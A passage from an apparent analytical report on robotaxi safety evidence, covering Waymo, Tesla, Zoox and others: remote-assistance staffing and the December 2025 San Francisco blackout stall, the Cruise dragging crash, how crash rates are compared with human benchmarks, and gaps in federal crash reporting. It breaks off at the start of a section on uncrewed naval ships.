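If nobody answers or the connection fails, the vehicle has to handle the situation without remote help. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. Aurora requires that an unanswered request not affect a truck's safety, and says the truck would, for example, pull off the freeway.

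The companies differ in how much they let a remote person do.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | One-way delay in the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Median 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, or drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Austin, Palo Alto | Not disclosed |
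| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | United States | Worst case 333 ms |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Usually 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms |

Tesla allows remote driving, but the remote operator can take control only at 2 mph or less. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February, Waymo had used it only in training.

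### What would show how autonomous a fleet is

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, but its cars had remote staff on call. A car that stops to request help in uncertain situations may crash very rarely and still depend heavily on people. To measure that dependence, an assessor would need to know how many requests the cars make per mile, how many of the staff's answers are wrong, how long the cars wait, and what they do when no answer comes.

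All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help. California's data provide some of this information, showing that Waymo's staff helped a stopped car about once every 200 miles in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo argues that the number of requests doesn't matter, because its cars resolve the vast majority without help before an agent answers. That is plausible, but it is a reason to publish the share of requests that needed an answer.

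Disengagement reports were no substitute for data on remote assistance. Markey's office cites a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly said he had intervened about 30 times a day, although Waymo reported only 21 disengagements over more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The two figures may measure different things, because a car that takes advice while driving itself hasn't disengaged.

Remote agents' wrong answers should be much easier to measure than deaths. With roughly 160,000 assisted stops in California in that quarter, an error rate of 0.1% would mean about 160 wrong answers. If an auditor checked 30,000 randomly chosen answers and found no mistakes, the error rate would probably be below one in 10,000. Waymo says it already measures its agents' correctness and handling time, but its letter does not include the results.

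Markey's office cites research suggesting that a transmission delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That matters for Tesla when a remote person is driving. For remote assistance, the total time between request and answer matters more. Waymo says only that its average is "a matter of seconds", which doesn't rule out a few very long waits.

### How many helpers a fleet needs

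Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. About half the agents are in the Philippines. The fleet drives more than four million miles a week. At the California rate, four million miles a week would produce about 120 assisted stops an hour, which ten agents could handle even if each stop took five minutes. The other agents presumably answer requests from cars that are still moving, deal with crashes and cleanliness checks, or wait in reserve.

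The average number of busy helpers is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each request takes. The table shows this average for a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars and for an emergency confined to 800 of them. None of the request rates are Waymo's.

| Situation | How often each car asks | Time per request | Helpers busy on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day, 3,000 cars | Every two hours | 30 seconds | 12.5 |
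| Emergency, 3,000 cars | Every five minutes | One minute | 600 |
| Emergency, 800 cars | Every five minutes | One minute | 160 |

On the normal day, 13 helpers would be too few because requests arrive unevenly. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random, shows that about 85% of requests would have to wait with 13 helpers, compared with about 4% with 20.

In the larger emergency, demand rises 48-fold because the cars send requests 24 times as often and each request takes twice as long to handle. Seventy helpers could answer only 70 requests a minute, so each car would drive for four minutes, wait about 38 minutes, and then get one minute of help. In the smaller emergency, each car would wait about six minutes per request, even if all 70 helpers assisted only the cars in that emergency.

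A company is unlikely to keep hundreds of people idle in case of an emergency, so it has to reduce the number of requests for help or take cars off the road. If better software cut requests to one per car every 50 minutes, the 800 cars would keep 16 helpers busy on average. However, the software would then be making decisions that the company had previously wanted a person to check.

### The San Francisco power cut

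On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark over much of the city. Waymo's cars correctly treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed.

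Cars waiting for an answer blocked traffic. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (ABC7 News) reports that city officials, using Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed. Many cars must have stopped more than once, because Waymo had only a little over 800 vehicles in the Bay Area (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). Accounts that describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis therefore overstate the number of cars.

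Most of the cars eventually moved by themselves. Waymo told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026) that its roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles and first responders moved two more. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports that stopped Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

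The city also struggled to reach Waymo. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the company's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold. At 4 p.m. Waymo was still telling reporters that its service was running. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo did not suspend rides until about 6 p.m., and it resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

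Safety researcher Philip Koopman told The Independent that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault (*Waymos blocked roads and caused chaos during San Francisco power outage*). He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble. Staffing limits support his view, because each additional car on the road lengthens the queue for remote assistance. But the software also contributed by requesting confirmation in a situation that would affect hundreds of cars at once.

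The power cut also disrupted mobile networks. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the cars lost contact with their base and that most of them then parked. Waymo instead emphasises the backlog. Both problems could have occurred, but they have different remedies, since extra staff can't help a car that has no signal. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo declined to provide details that might have helped outsiders tell the two apart.

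Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Afterwards it sent all its cars software that uses information about regional outages, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It also changed its emergency procedures, gave its hotline staff more training, and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives would not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges, or commit to having the cars automatically obey the city's notices to avoid an emergency scene.

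The changes addressed dark signals, but other events have since stopped several cars at once. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymos got stuck among crowds and closed roads in San Francisco, some until their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). The November floods there also stopped several cars at once.

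### Why crash and stoppage rates miss common-cause failures

The rate of stoppages per mile does not show whether cars get stuck one at a time or all together. Suppose each of 800 cars gets stuck for ten minutes once every 1,000 hours, independently of the others. On average, about 0.13 cars are stuck at any moment, and the chance that five or more are stuck at once is about three in ten million. A second fleet has the same rate per mile, but its cars never get stuck alone. Instead, a single fault stops all 800 for ten minutes every 1,000 hours and blocks the city.

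A larger fleet accumulates miles faster but provides little extra evidence about faults that affect every car, because triggers such as earthquakes and power cuts don't become more frequent as the fleet grows. If a fleet runs for a year without a city-wide stoppage, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about three such stoppages a year, whether the fleet has 80 cars or 8,000.

Cars can fail together because they share software, maps, a mobile network or a pool of remote staff. Waymo has four support centres and can move work between them if one closes. This protects it against a fire in one building, but not against a surge in requests from everywhere. Cars can also physically block one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which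 is hard if the system treats each one independently.

The response to a shared fault can also affect every city. In November 2026, Waymo stopped carrying riders on freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) in the Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА. The company continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

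### The Cruise crash and what happened after the impact

The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 involved only one robotaxi, but every car in the fleet shared the software that made the crash worse. A human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which braked but hit her. The ADS misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a collision.

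A test that ended at the moment of impact would have missed this failure. Waymo's letter says its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from a person, but it does not explain how a car checks that nobody is underneath. Testers could examine this on a track by placing soft dummies beside, in front of and under the car after an impact and checking whether it stays still when it should.

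The crash also showed how much regulators depend on the company for information. Cruise's first report to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. California's DMV said Cruise did not show it the video of the second movement at their first meeting, which Cruise disputed. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in 2024 over the incomplete reporting. Because the company holds the camera footage, sensor logs and remote assistance records, a regulator needs complete copies promptly rather than a summary or a selected clip.

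### Testing the whole operation

A company can run a load test of its remote support before the next blackout by replaying the requests from 20 December to its staff and software, then increasing the number of cars until the waits become unacceptable. This would show how many cars it could run during an emergency and how early it should suspend service. Zoox says it monitors how busy its helpers are and can put fewer robotaxis on the road if necessary. A load test could show whether it would do so soon enough.

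Engineers can also cut a car's connection at a junction, in a tunnel or beside a fire station, and record where it stops. If 300 such tests produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be just under 1%. At that rate, if a fleet of 800 lost its connection, about eight cars would block traffic. The tests should include disconnecting many cars on the same streets, since there may not be enough kerb space for 20 cars to stop at once.

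Drills with emergency services would test the parts of the response that involve people outside the company. A 2024 California law requires companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds by 1 July 2026. That standard is useful, but a quick answer doesn't guarantee that the car is moved quickly. *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that San Francisco's traffic centre has spent about 20 minutes per call with Waymo on driverless car incidents since 2024. A drill should measure the time until the road is clear, including cases in which remote staff can't move the car.

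The city had warned about this well before the power cut. In August 2023, when California was deciding whether to let Cruise and Waymo expand, the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) said driverless cars were increasingly interfering with fire and medical crews, and opposed letting the companies grow at their own discretion. A regulator could instead let fleets grow in stages, requiring a successful drill before each increase. In the hypothetical emergency, 70 helpers could keep up with 350 cars but not with 800, so success with a small fleet wouldn't show that a larger one was ready. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the companies can handle an earthquake.

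Outside audits can check things that drills do not, such as training and record-keeping. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's remote assistance centres. It examined whether staff were giving advice rather than driving, and concluded that the company followed an industry guide to best practice. Waymo's description of the audit doesn't mention a test of how many requests the centres could handle at once.

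Federal crash data don't fill these gaps. They leave out incidents without a crash, such as a stalled car delaying an ambulance. Even for crashes, NHTSA's single category for remote driving and remote assistance is little help. Teoh and colleagues found that every driverless crash coded "remote" from 2021 to 2024 involved a Cruise vehicle, while every one coded "none" involved a Waymo. Since Waymo also uses remote assistance, the codes seem to reflect how each company filled in the form, not whether a person was helping the car when it crashed.

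## What the crash records of driverless fleets show

Once a fleet runs without safety drivers, its crashes show how it performs in real traffic, including any help from remote staff. Comparing these crashes fairly with those of human drivers is difficult. Between 2021 and 2024, driverless Waymos had 372 reported contacts on public roads, or about 7.4 per million miles, while police recorded 4.06 crash involvements per million miles for human drivers in the same urban areas. But Teoh and colleagues, who assembled both counts, put Waymo's rate 68% below the human one, because they judged most of the 372 contacts too slight for a human driver to have reported.

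### How to build a fair comparison

Comparing driverless and human crash rates requires counting the same kind of event for both. Until June 2025, the federal Standing General Order (SGO) required companies to report any contact that might have caused damage, whereas police records mostly cover crashes that meet a damage threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. In 41% of the vehicle crashes that Waymo has reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo therefore compares only outcomes that both kinds of record capture fairly well: any injury, an airbag deployment, and a serious injury or death. An injury counts whether the person was inside or outside the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues instead read every report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

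A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles. If a driverless car covers 100 miles and hits a car from outside its fleet, that is one crash per 100 miles. The driverless car looks twice as dangerous, although all three drivers crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo uses this example to explain why it counts crashed vehicles for both human drivers and its own fleet. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. The national human rate was therefore 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and only the second figure is comparable with a fleet's.

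Human drivers also fail to report many crashes to police, including about 32% of injury crashes, NHTSA estimates. To allow for this, Waymo in effect divides the police-recorded injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. It makes no such correction for serious injuries. It makes none for airbag crashes either, because no estimate of their underreporting exists.

The last adjustment is for where the fleet drives. If a city's centre has 6 injury crashes per million miles, its suburbs have 2, and people do a quarter of their driving in the centre, the city's average is 3. A robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 5. Waymo makes this calculation with map cells of about half a square mile, weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. For driving up to July 2024, the weighting raised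 the human injury benchmark from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles, according to the release notes to Waymo's data page (Waymo, 2025).

Researchers have collected such practices in the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), which Waymo says is on its way to becoming an international standard. It recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, because the same lead in miles per crash can correspond to different reductions in crashes. A fleet that goes 1 million miles between crashes where humans go 750,000 has 25% fewer crashes per mile than humans. A fleet that goes 500,000 miles where humans go 250,000 has the same 250,000-mile lead but 50% fewer crashes per mile. Some of the people who wrote the checklist also worked on the Waymo, IIHS and insurance studies described below, which helps explain why those studies broadly agree about method.

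### What the main studies found

| Study | Driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's data page, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| | | Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| | | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
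| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 50 million | Police-reportable | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| | | Injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |

The intervals for Waymo's data page come from applying the exact Poisson formula to its crash counts and treating the human benchmark as known, so they account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. The result of Teoh and colleagues is based on 64 crashes, of which 14 caused a known injury and another seven had unknown injury status. Counting all seven as injury crashes, and doing the same with the unknown cases in the human data, would lower the reduction from 81% to about 75%.

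Waymo's researchers have also published their method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025 and sorted crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was at intersections, where injury crashes between vehicles were 96% less frequent than among human drivers (interval 87–99%) and airbag crashes were 91% less frequent (76–98%). No crash type was significantly more frequent than among human drivers.

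The data page covers nearly five times the miles and shows the same pattern. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with another vehicle at intersections, and Waymo had 15. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, of which Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. These crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The differences in head-on and secondary crashes in which an airbag deployed could still be due to chance. Waymo had nine such head-on crashes where human drivers would have had 13, and 19 such secondary crashes where they would have had 30.

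An earlier paper from the same group, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million miles. The present rate of 0.67 is higher, but the earlier rate is based on about three crashes, a count consistent with any true rate from 0.09 to 1.2. Waymo has also since widened its definition of an injury crash and moved into other cities.

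Insurance claims provide a check independent of police records and federal crash reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared the liability claims of Waymo's fleet with those of human drivers from the same zip codes. Over the first 3.8 million miles, property damage claims were 76% less frequent and there were no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a second study, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims, both statistically significant. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of recent car models.

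Liability claims are a narrower measure than crashes because they arise only when somebody seeks payment from the fleet. A car that other drivers often hit from behind can still have few claims against it. That may be why the reduction in injury claims is larger than the reduction in injury crashes. Waymo staff also took part in the claims study, which makes it less independent than the IIHS study.

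### What kinds of crash the cars have

The newest study, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), is a single-author preprint that compares the mix of crash types between automated vehicles and human drivers, without using mileage. Jang used a language model to sort 2,450 federal reports from all operators into the crash types used in a national sample of police-recorded crashes. The comparison with human drivers uses the 828 reports from 2021–2024, and the main results use the 576 of these with no driver on board.

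Two differences held under every definition Jang tried. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of crashes as they do among human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was between a fifth and just over half of the human share. The result for turning crashes is less certain, because the reports' coded fields can't be used to check how well the model recognised such turns. Both results are consistent with the reductions Waymo reports in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

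The clearest difference between driverless and human-driven cars is in rear-end crashes. Across all human-driven vehicles, one vehicle strikes for each one struck. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 0.12 times for each time they were struck (interval 0.05–0.23). Teoh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared crashes per mile. Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, based on two crashes, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The interval for the second figure runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so it is only weak evidence that people hit Waymos less than they hit each other.

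A car that brakes abruptly for no good reason would be struck more often and would also lower Jang's ratio. Jang checked for this by looking at how often the cars were already stationary when struck, and found no sign of it in rear-end crashes. But that check cannot detect a car that was still slowing when the vehicle behind hit it.

### One percentage from two very different benchmarks

Waymo and the IIHS researchers both find about 80% fewer injury crashes, but they use very different human injury rates, so the second result does not clearly confirm the first. Waymo's human rate is 3.77 per million miles, and the IIHS researchers' is 1.49. For San Francisco, the rates are 6.71 and 1.27.

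The percentages agree because each study applies its own counting rule to both human drivers and Waymo's cars. Waymo's rule includes slight injuries that nobody reported to the police, so the rate is high for human drivers and fairly high, at 0.67, for Waymo's cars. Teoh and colleagues left out crashes in which, for instance, someone complained of pain and then drove off. This lowers the human rate by a factor of 2.5 and Waymo's by 2.4.

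Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes shows where the rest of the difference lies.

| City | Waymo's human benchmark | Same, without the correction for unreported crashes | Human rate of Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction accounts for essentially the whole gap. The match is probably partly luck, since the two studies cover different years and areas, but it suggests that neither contains a large error for those cities. In San Francisco, a gap of a factor of 3.6 remains. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area, which includes Oakland and much else around the bay, because official mileage exists for it. Waymo's cars mostly stayed within the city during those years, and Waymo's benchmark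 gives extra weight to the parts of the city where they drive most. Dense streets have more crashes per mile, so the focus on the city and the extra weighting both raise Waymo's benchmark.

The right crash rate to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. To judge whether a Waymo drives better than the people around it, one needs the local rate. Data for the wider area are simpler and more official, but the comparison is harder on Waymo because it sets downtown driving against a good deal of suburban driving. Waymo's approach is closer to the question most people have in mind, but it involves more modelling. Waymo's overall figure also depends heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but only 30% of the miles.

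The reduction in injury crashes falls to 53% in a deliberately harsh comparison, which sets Waymo's own count in these four cities against the human rates of Teoh and colleagues, with no weighting or correction for unreported crashes. That figure understates the difference because it includes slight injuries only on Waymo's side. The exact percentage is therefore much less certain than the intervals imply, but Waymo's rate is clearly lower than the human rate.

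### What this means for claims about one city

Waymo's injury crash rate varies less between cities than the human benchmarks it is compared with. Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmarks range from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction calculated for a city, such as 65% in Los Angeles or 90% in San Francisco, therefore depends more on the benchmark than on the cars. The San Francisco reduction falls to 64% when the benchmark covers the wider San Francisco area and is corrected for unreported crashes.

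Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes of every severity in San Francisco was only 35% lower than that of human drivers. With just 25 crashes, an exact calculation gives an interval from 4% to 58%. The 35% figure probably understates Waymo's advantage. Waymo stopped showing police-reported crashes on its data page in 2025 because, it said, police records in California systematically miss crashes that only damage property. The study's data also suggest this, since 53% of the recorded human crashes around San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% around Phoenix. Arizona's lower damage threshold explains some of that difference.

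The official mileage for the San Francisco area is also odd because it jumped from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024 while recorded crashes fell slightly. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in how the state reports mileage. If the mileage had stayed at its 2023 level, Waymo's 2024 crash rate would have been 46% below the human rate instead of 31%.

The IIHS study found no advantage for Waymo in one city, Austin. Waymo's crash rate there was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had 1.9. Two crashes are compatible with anything from a rate 87% below the human one to a rate nearly four times as high, so the result is almost no evidence either way. Waymo has since driven 21.1 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Its injury rate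 would still be 63% lower when compared with the lower human rate of Teoh and colleagues, again without any correction.

### Empty cars

Part of the fall in injuries has nothing to do with driving, because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car, and 81% of those damaged only property, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone aboard. Jang found that 14% of crashes with an empty driverless car caused an injury, compared with 44% when the car was occupied and 66% for human-driven vehicles. Jang concluded that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity.

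That 42% is about how often a crash injures someone, not how often the cars crash. If crashes of empty Waymos had injured people as often as crashes of Waymos with passengers, the injury count in the IIHS study would have been about 40% higher, and the reduction would have been 74% instead of 81%. This estimate is uncertain because cars with passengers drive at different times and on different routes from empty ones. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes. This is a good answer, and it is consistent with a correction of only a few percentage points.

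Driving without a rider can be a benefit because it exposes fewer people to each crash, but it also adds traffic. In California, Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a rider, so each passenger mile takes about 1.9 miles of driving. An 82% reduction per mile becomes about 66% per passenger mile for someone who would otherwise have driven alone. The reduction would shrink less for a passenger who would otherwise have hailed a human driver, since those drivers also cover many miles between fares.

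### Who supplies the figures, and who judges them

Waymo supplies the mileage for its own studies and for the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues, so an error in it would affect them all. Waymo would need to have overstated its miles more than fivefold to erase the 82% reduction in injuries, and more than threefold to erase the 68% reduction in the IIHS study. Waymo also files mileage with California's regulators, who can penalise false reports, but the company produces those figures too.

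Waymo publishes the list of crashes behind each result and its miles in each map cell, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. In October 2024, Waymo thanked two outsiders for prompting some of the changes in a revision of the calculation. The revision began to count injuries of unknown severity, which reclassified four earlier crashes to Waymo's disadvantage. It also introduced the weighting by location, which worked in Waymo's favour.

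The IIHS study has a different weakness because it relies on researchers' reading of short narratives. Three researchers coded each case, and at least two had to agree on the final coding. As a check, they looked at how often the reports mentioned police involvement, and found it in 16% of the crashes they had judged not reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the reportable ones. They also counted every doubtful case against Waymo. Leaving those out would have reduced Waymo's crashes from 64 to 25 and made its rate 88% lower than the human rate.

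Coders' errors of judgement could change the 68% reduction but are unlikely to eliminate it. The coders judged 308 driverless Waymo contacts not reportable, and they would need to have misjudged 139 of them for Waymo's rate to equal the human rate. Jang's language model, using a similar written rule, marked 27% of a comparable set of crashes as reportable or doubtful, compared with 22% for the IIHS coders. If the model marked the same excess among the driverless Waymo contacts, the reduction would be about 61%.

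### Which human drivers, and which roads

One objection to Waymo's studies is that the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo answers that the studies measure the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover in each city. Both points are fair, but they don't settle whether the cars drive better than a careful person.

A rough calculation suggests that removing drunk drivers alone from the comparison would not change much. Suppose they make up a tenth of the drivers in injury crashes but cover only a hundredth of the miles. Without them, the human rate would fall by 9%, and Waymo's reduction would go from 82% to 80%. Attention matters more, because almost everyone is distracted at times. To match Waymo's figure, an always careful driver would need 82% fewer injury crashes than average, including those that other people cause.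 The insurance comparison with newer cars lowered the reductions by only two percentage points, which suggests that older human-driven vehicles don't explain the result either.

Slower streets are harder to rule out as a partial explanation. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, though the limit is missing for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Weighting by half-square-mile cells corrects for differences between neighbourhoods, but not between a side street and the main road beside it, so the benchmark is too high if the cars use side streets more than human drivers do. Time of day may have the opposite effect. The benchmark doesn't allow for the higher crash rates late at night, and about 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human crashes.

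Both sets of results leave out freeways for human drivers as well as for Waymo, so the omission doesn't favour either. But the results can't show how the cars would do on freeways, where 22% of the human drivers' police-recorded crashes happened in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied. This gap matters now that California has barred Waymo from the state's freeways over concerns about construction zones. Waymo says it will publish separate freeway results when it has enough miles.

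### Other cities and other companies

Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in new cities or for other operators. New cities are the smaller concern, as long as they resemble the current ones. Waymo's injury crash rate has stayed within a narrow range across five quite different places, which is better evidence that its results carry over than the percentage reduction in any single city. Its advantage could still shrink in a city where human drivers crash less often. If human drivers there had 1.5 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo kept its average of 0.67, the reduction would be 55%.

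One company's crash record is a poor guide to another's. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared two driverless fleets in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo's fleet crashed less often than the human drivers, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often. The fleets were small at the time, Waymo's having driven about a million miles and Cruise's three-quarters of a million, and the counts included minor crashes. But both companies drove in the same city under the same regulators, and both had permission to operate without a driver.

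The federal crash reports that Teoh and colleagues coded are consistent with this. They judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes to be possibly police-reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Among the driverless crashes, side-on "T-bone" collisions made up 29% for Cruise and 17% for Waymo. These shares don't measure how often Cruise crashed, because the study lacked the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Neither these shares nor Waymo's good results can be used to estimate the crash rate of Tesla, Zoox or any other operator.

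### What the federal crash reports leave out

Almost everything outsiders know about driverless fleet crashes comes from reports required by the Standing General Order (SGO). NHTSA issued the order in 2021, mainly to find defects, and it covers crashes in which the automation was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The SGO was not designed for calculating crash rates, and the same crash can appear several times because the company, its parent and its contractor may each have to report it and then send updates. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents before they could begin their analysis.

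On 16 June 2025 an amended order raised the reporting threshold for crashes without injuries. Companies now have to report them if the damage exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they have to report a crash only if no other vehicle was involved or if the automated vehicle struck another vehicle or object. For example, a company must report a crash in which its robotaxi backs into a parked car and causes $300 of damage, but not one in which a human driver backs into its robotaxi and causes the same damage.

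The June 2025 change in reporting rules may suit a search for defects, but it distorts the statistics. The share of reported crashes in which the automated car struck something else should rise even if its driving has not changed. Waymo stopped comparing its total of minor crashes with that of human drivers because no human crash data follow the same rule. Crashes involving injuries or airbag deployments must still be reported, so the main results on Waymo's data page should remain comparable with earlier ones.

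The amendment also removed useful details, including the zip code and whether the police were investigating. NHTSA restored the zip code in September 2025. The injury scale still doesn't match the one police use, so Waymo has to request police reports to identify serious injuries.

Towing records are easy to misread. In Jang's set, 791 reports recorded a tow of the automated vehicle alone, and 159 recorded a tow of the other party's vehicle. Operators often tow an automated vehicle because it has lost a sensor and can no longer drive itself, so the higher count doesn't mean that the automated vehicles were more badly damaged. If every tow were treated as a sign of a severe crash, backing crashes would make up ten times as large a share of severe crashes as they do among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained in the severe group.

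Much of what happened in a crash appears only in the narrative, which the operator writes. Nearly all the narratives that Teoh and colleagues read had redactions, and some were redacted entirely. Others omit important facts. Jang's model classified 18% of crashes with a coded airbag deployment as not worth reporting to the police because the narrative never mentioned the airbag. The wording can also mislead. In 26 crashes, the coded point of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle, but given the operator's narrative, the model classified it as the striking vehicle in only seven.

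Redaction does the most harm when a company's record is short, because each crash then matters more to the assessment. Outsiders can use coded speeds and points of contact to partly test Tesla's claim that others hit its stationary cars. But if an operator withholds the narrative, they can't tell from the report whether the car was waiting at a red light or had stopped in the road for no reason. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to forbid complete redaction and to replace vague phrases such as "minor damage" with standard codes for dented panels, broken glass and damaged sensors.

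No federal rule requires companies to report their mileage, which is the most serious gap in the crash records. Some of Tesla's 43 robotaxi reports in the federal data involve cars with a safety monitor aboard, so dividing the total by Tesla's published driverless miles would give a meaningless rate. Teoh and colleagues propose that every operator report its miles each month by location, listing driverless and supervised miles separately.

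They also ask for one clearly marked record per crash, because reading hundreds of narratives by hand will soon be impractical. Their study covers less than a fifth of the driverless miles Waymo had reported by June 2026, and the order's new thresholds apply to more than half of those miles. Until an independent group repeats the work on recent data, the evidence for the current fleet comes mainly from Waymo.

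## Uncrewed ships and military vehicles: testing with few miles and no human benchmark

Waymo's crash record covers 271.3 million driverless miles. The US Navy has no comparable record for its large uncrewed surface ships. Its main prototypes are the four Overlord vessels plus Sea Hunter, Seahawk and Defiant, and it wants their successors to cross oceans and stay at sea for weeks. Seven prototypes of several designs won't produce enough rare failures to estimate how often they happen.

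Breakdowns also matter more at sea. A robotaxi that can't continue should stop somewhere safe, but a ship that loses power far from land drifts until somebody reaches it. The records of crewed ships don't show how long an engine will run without maintenance or repair, because engineers on board change filters and fix small faults before the faults stop the ship. Those records reflect the machinery and the crew together, just as a supervised car's crash record reflects both the software and the safety driver.

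### The 720-hour rule

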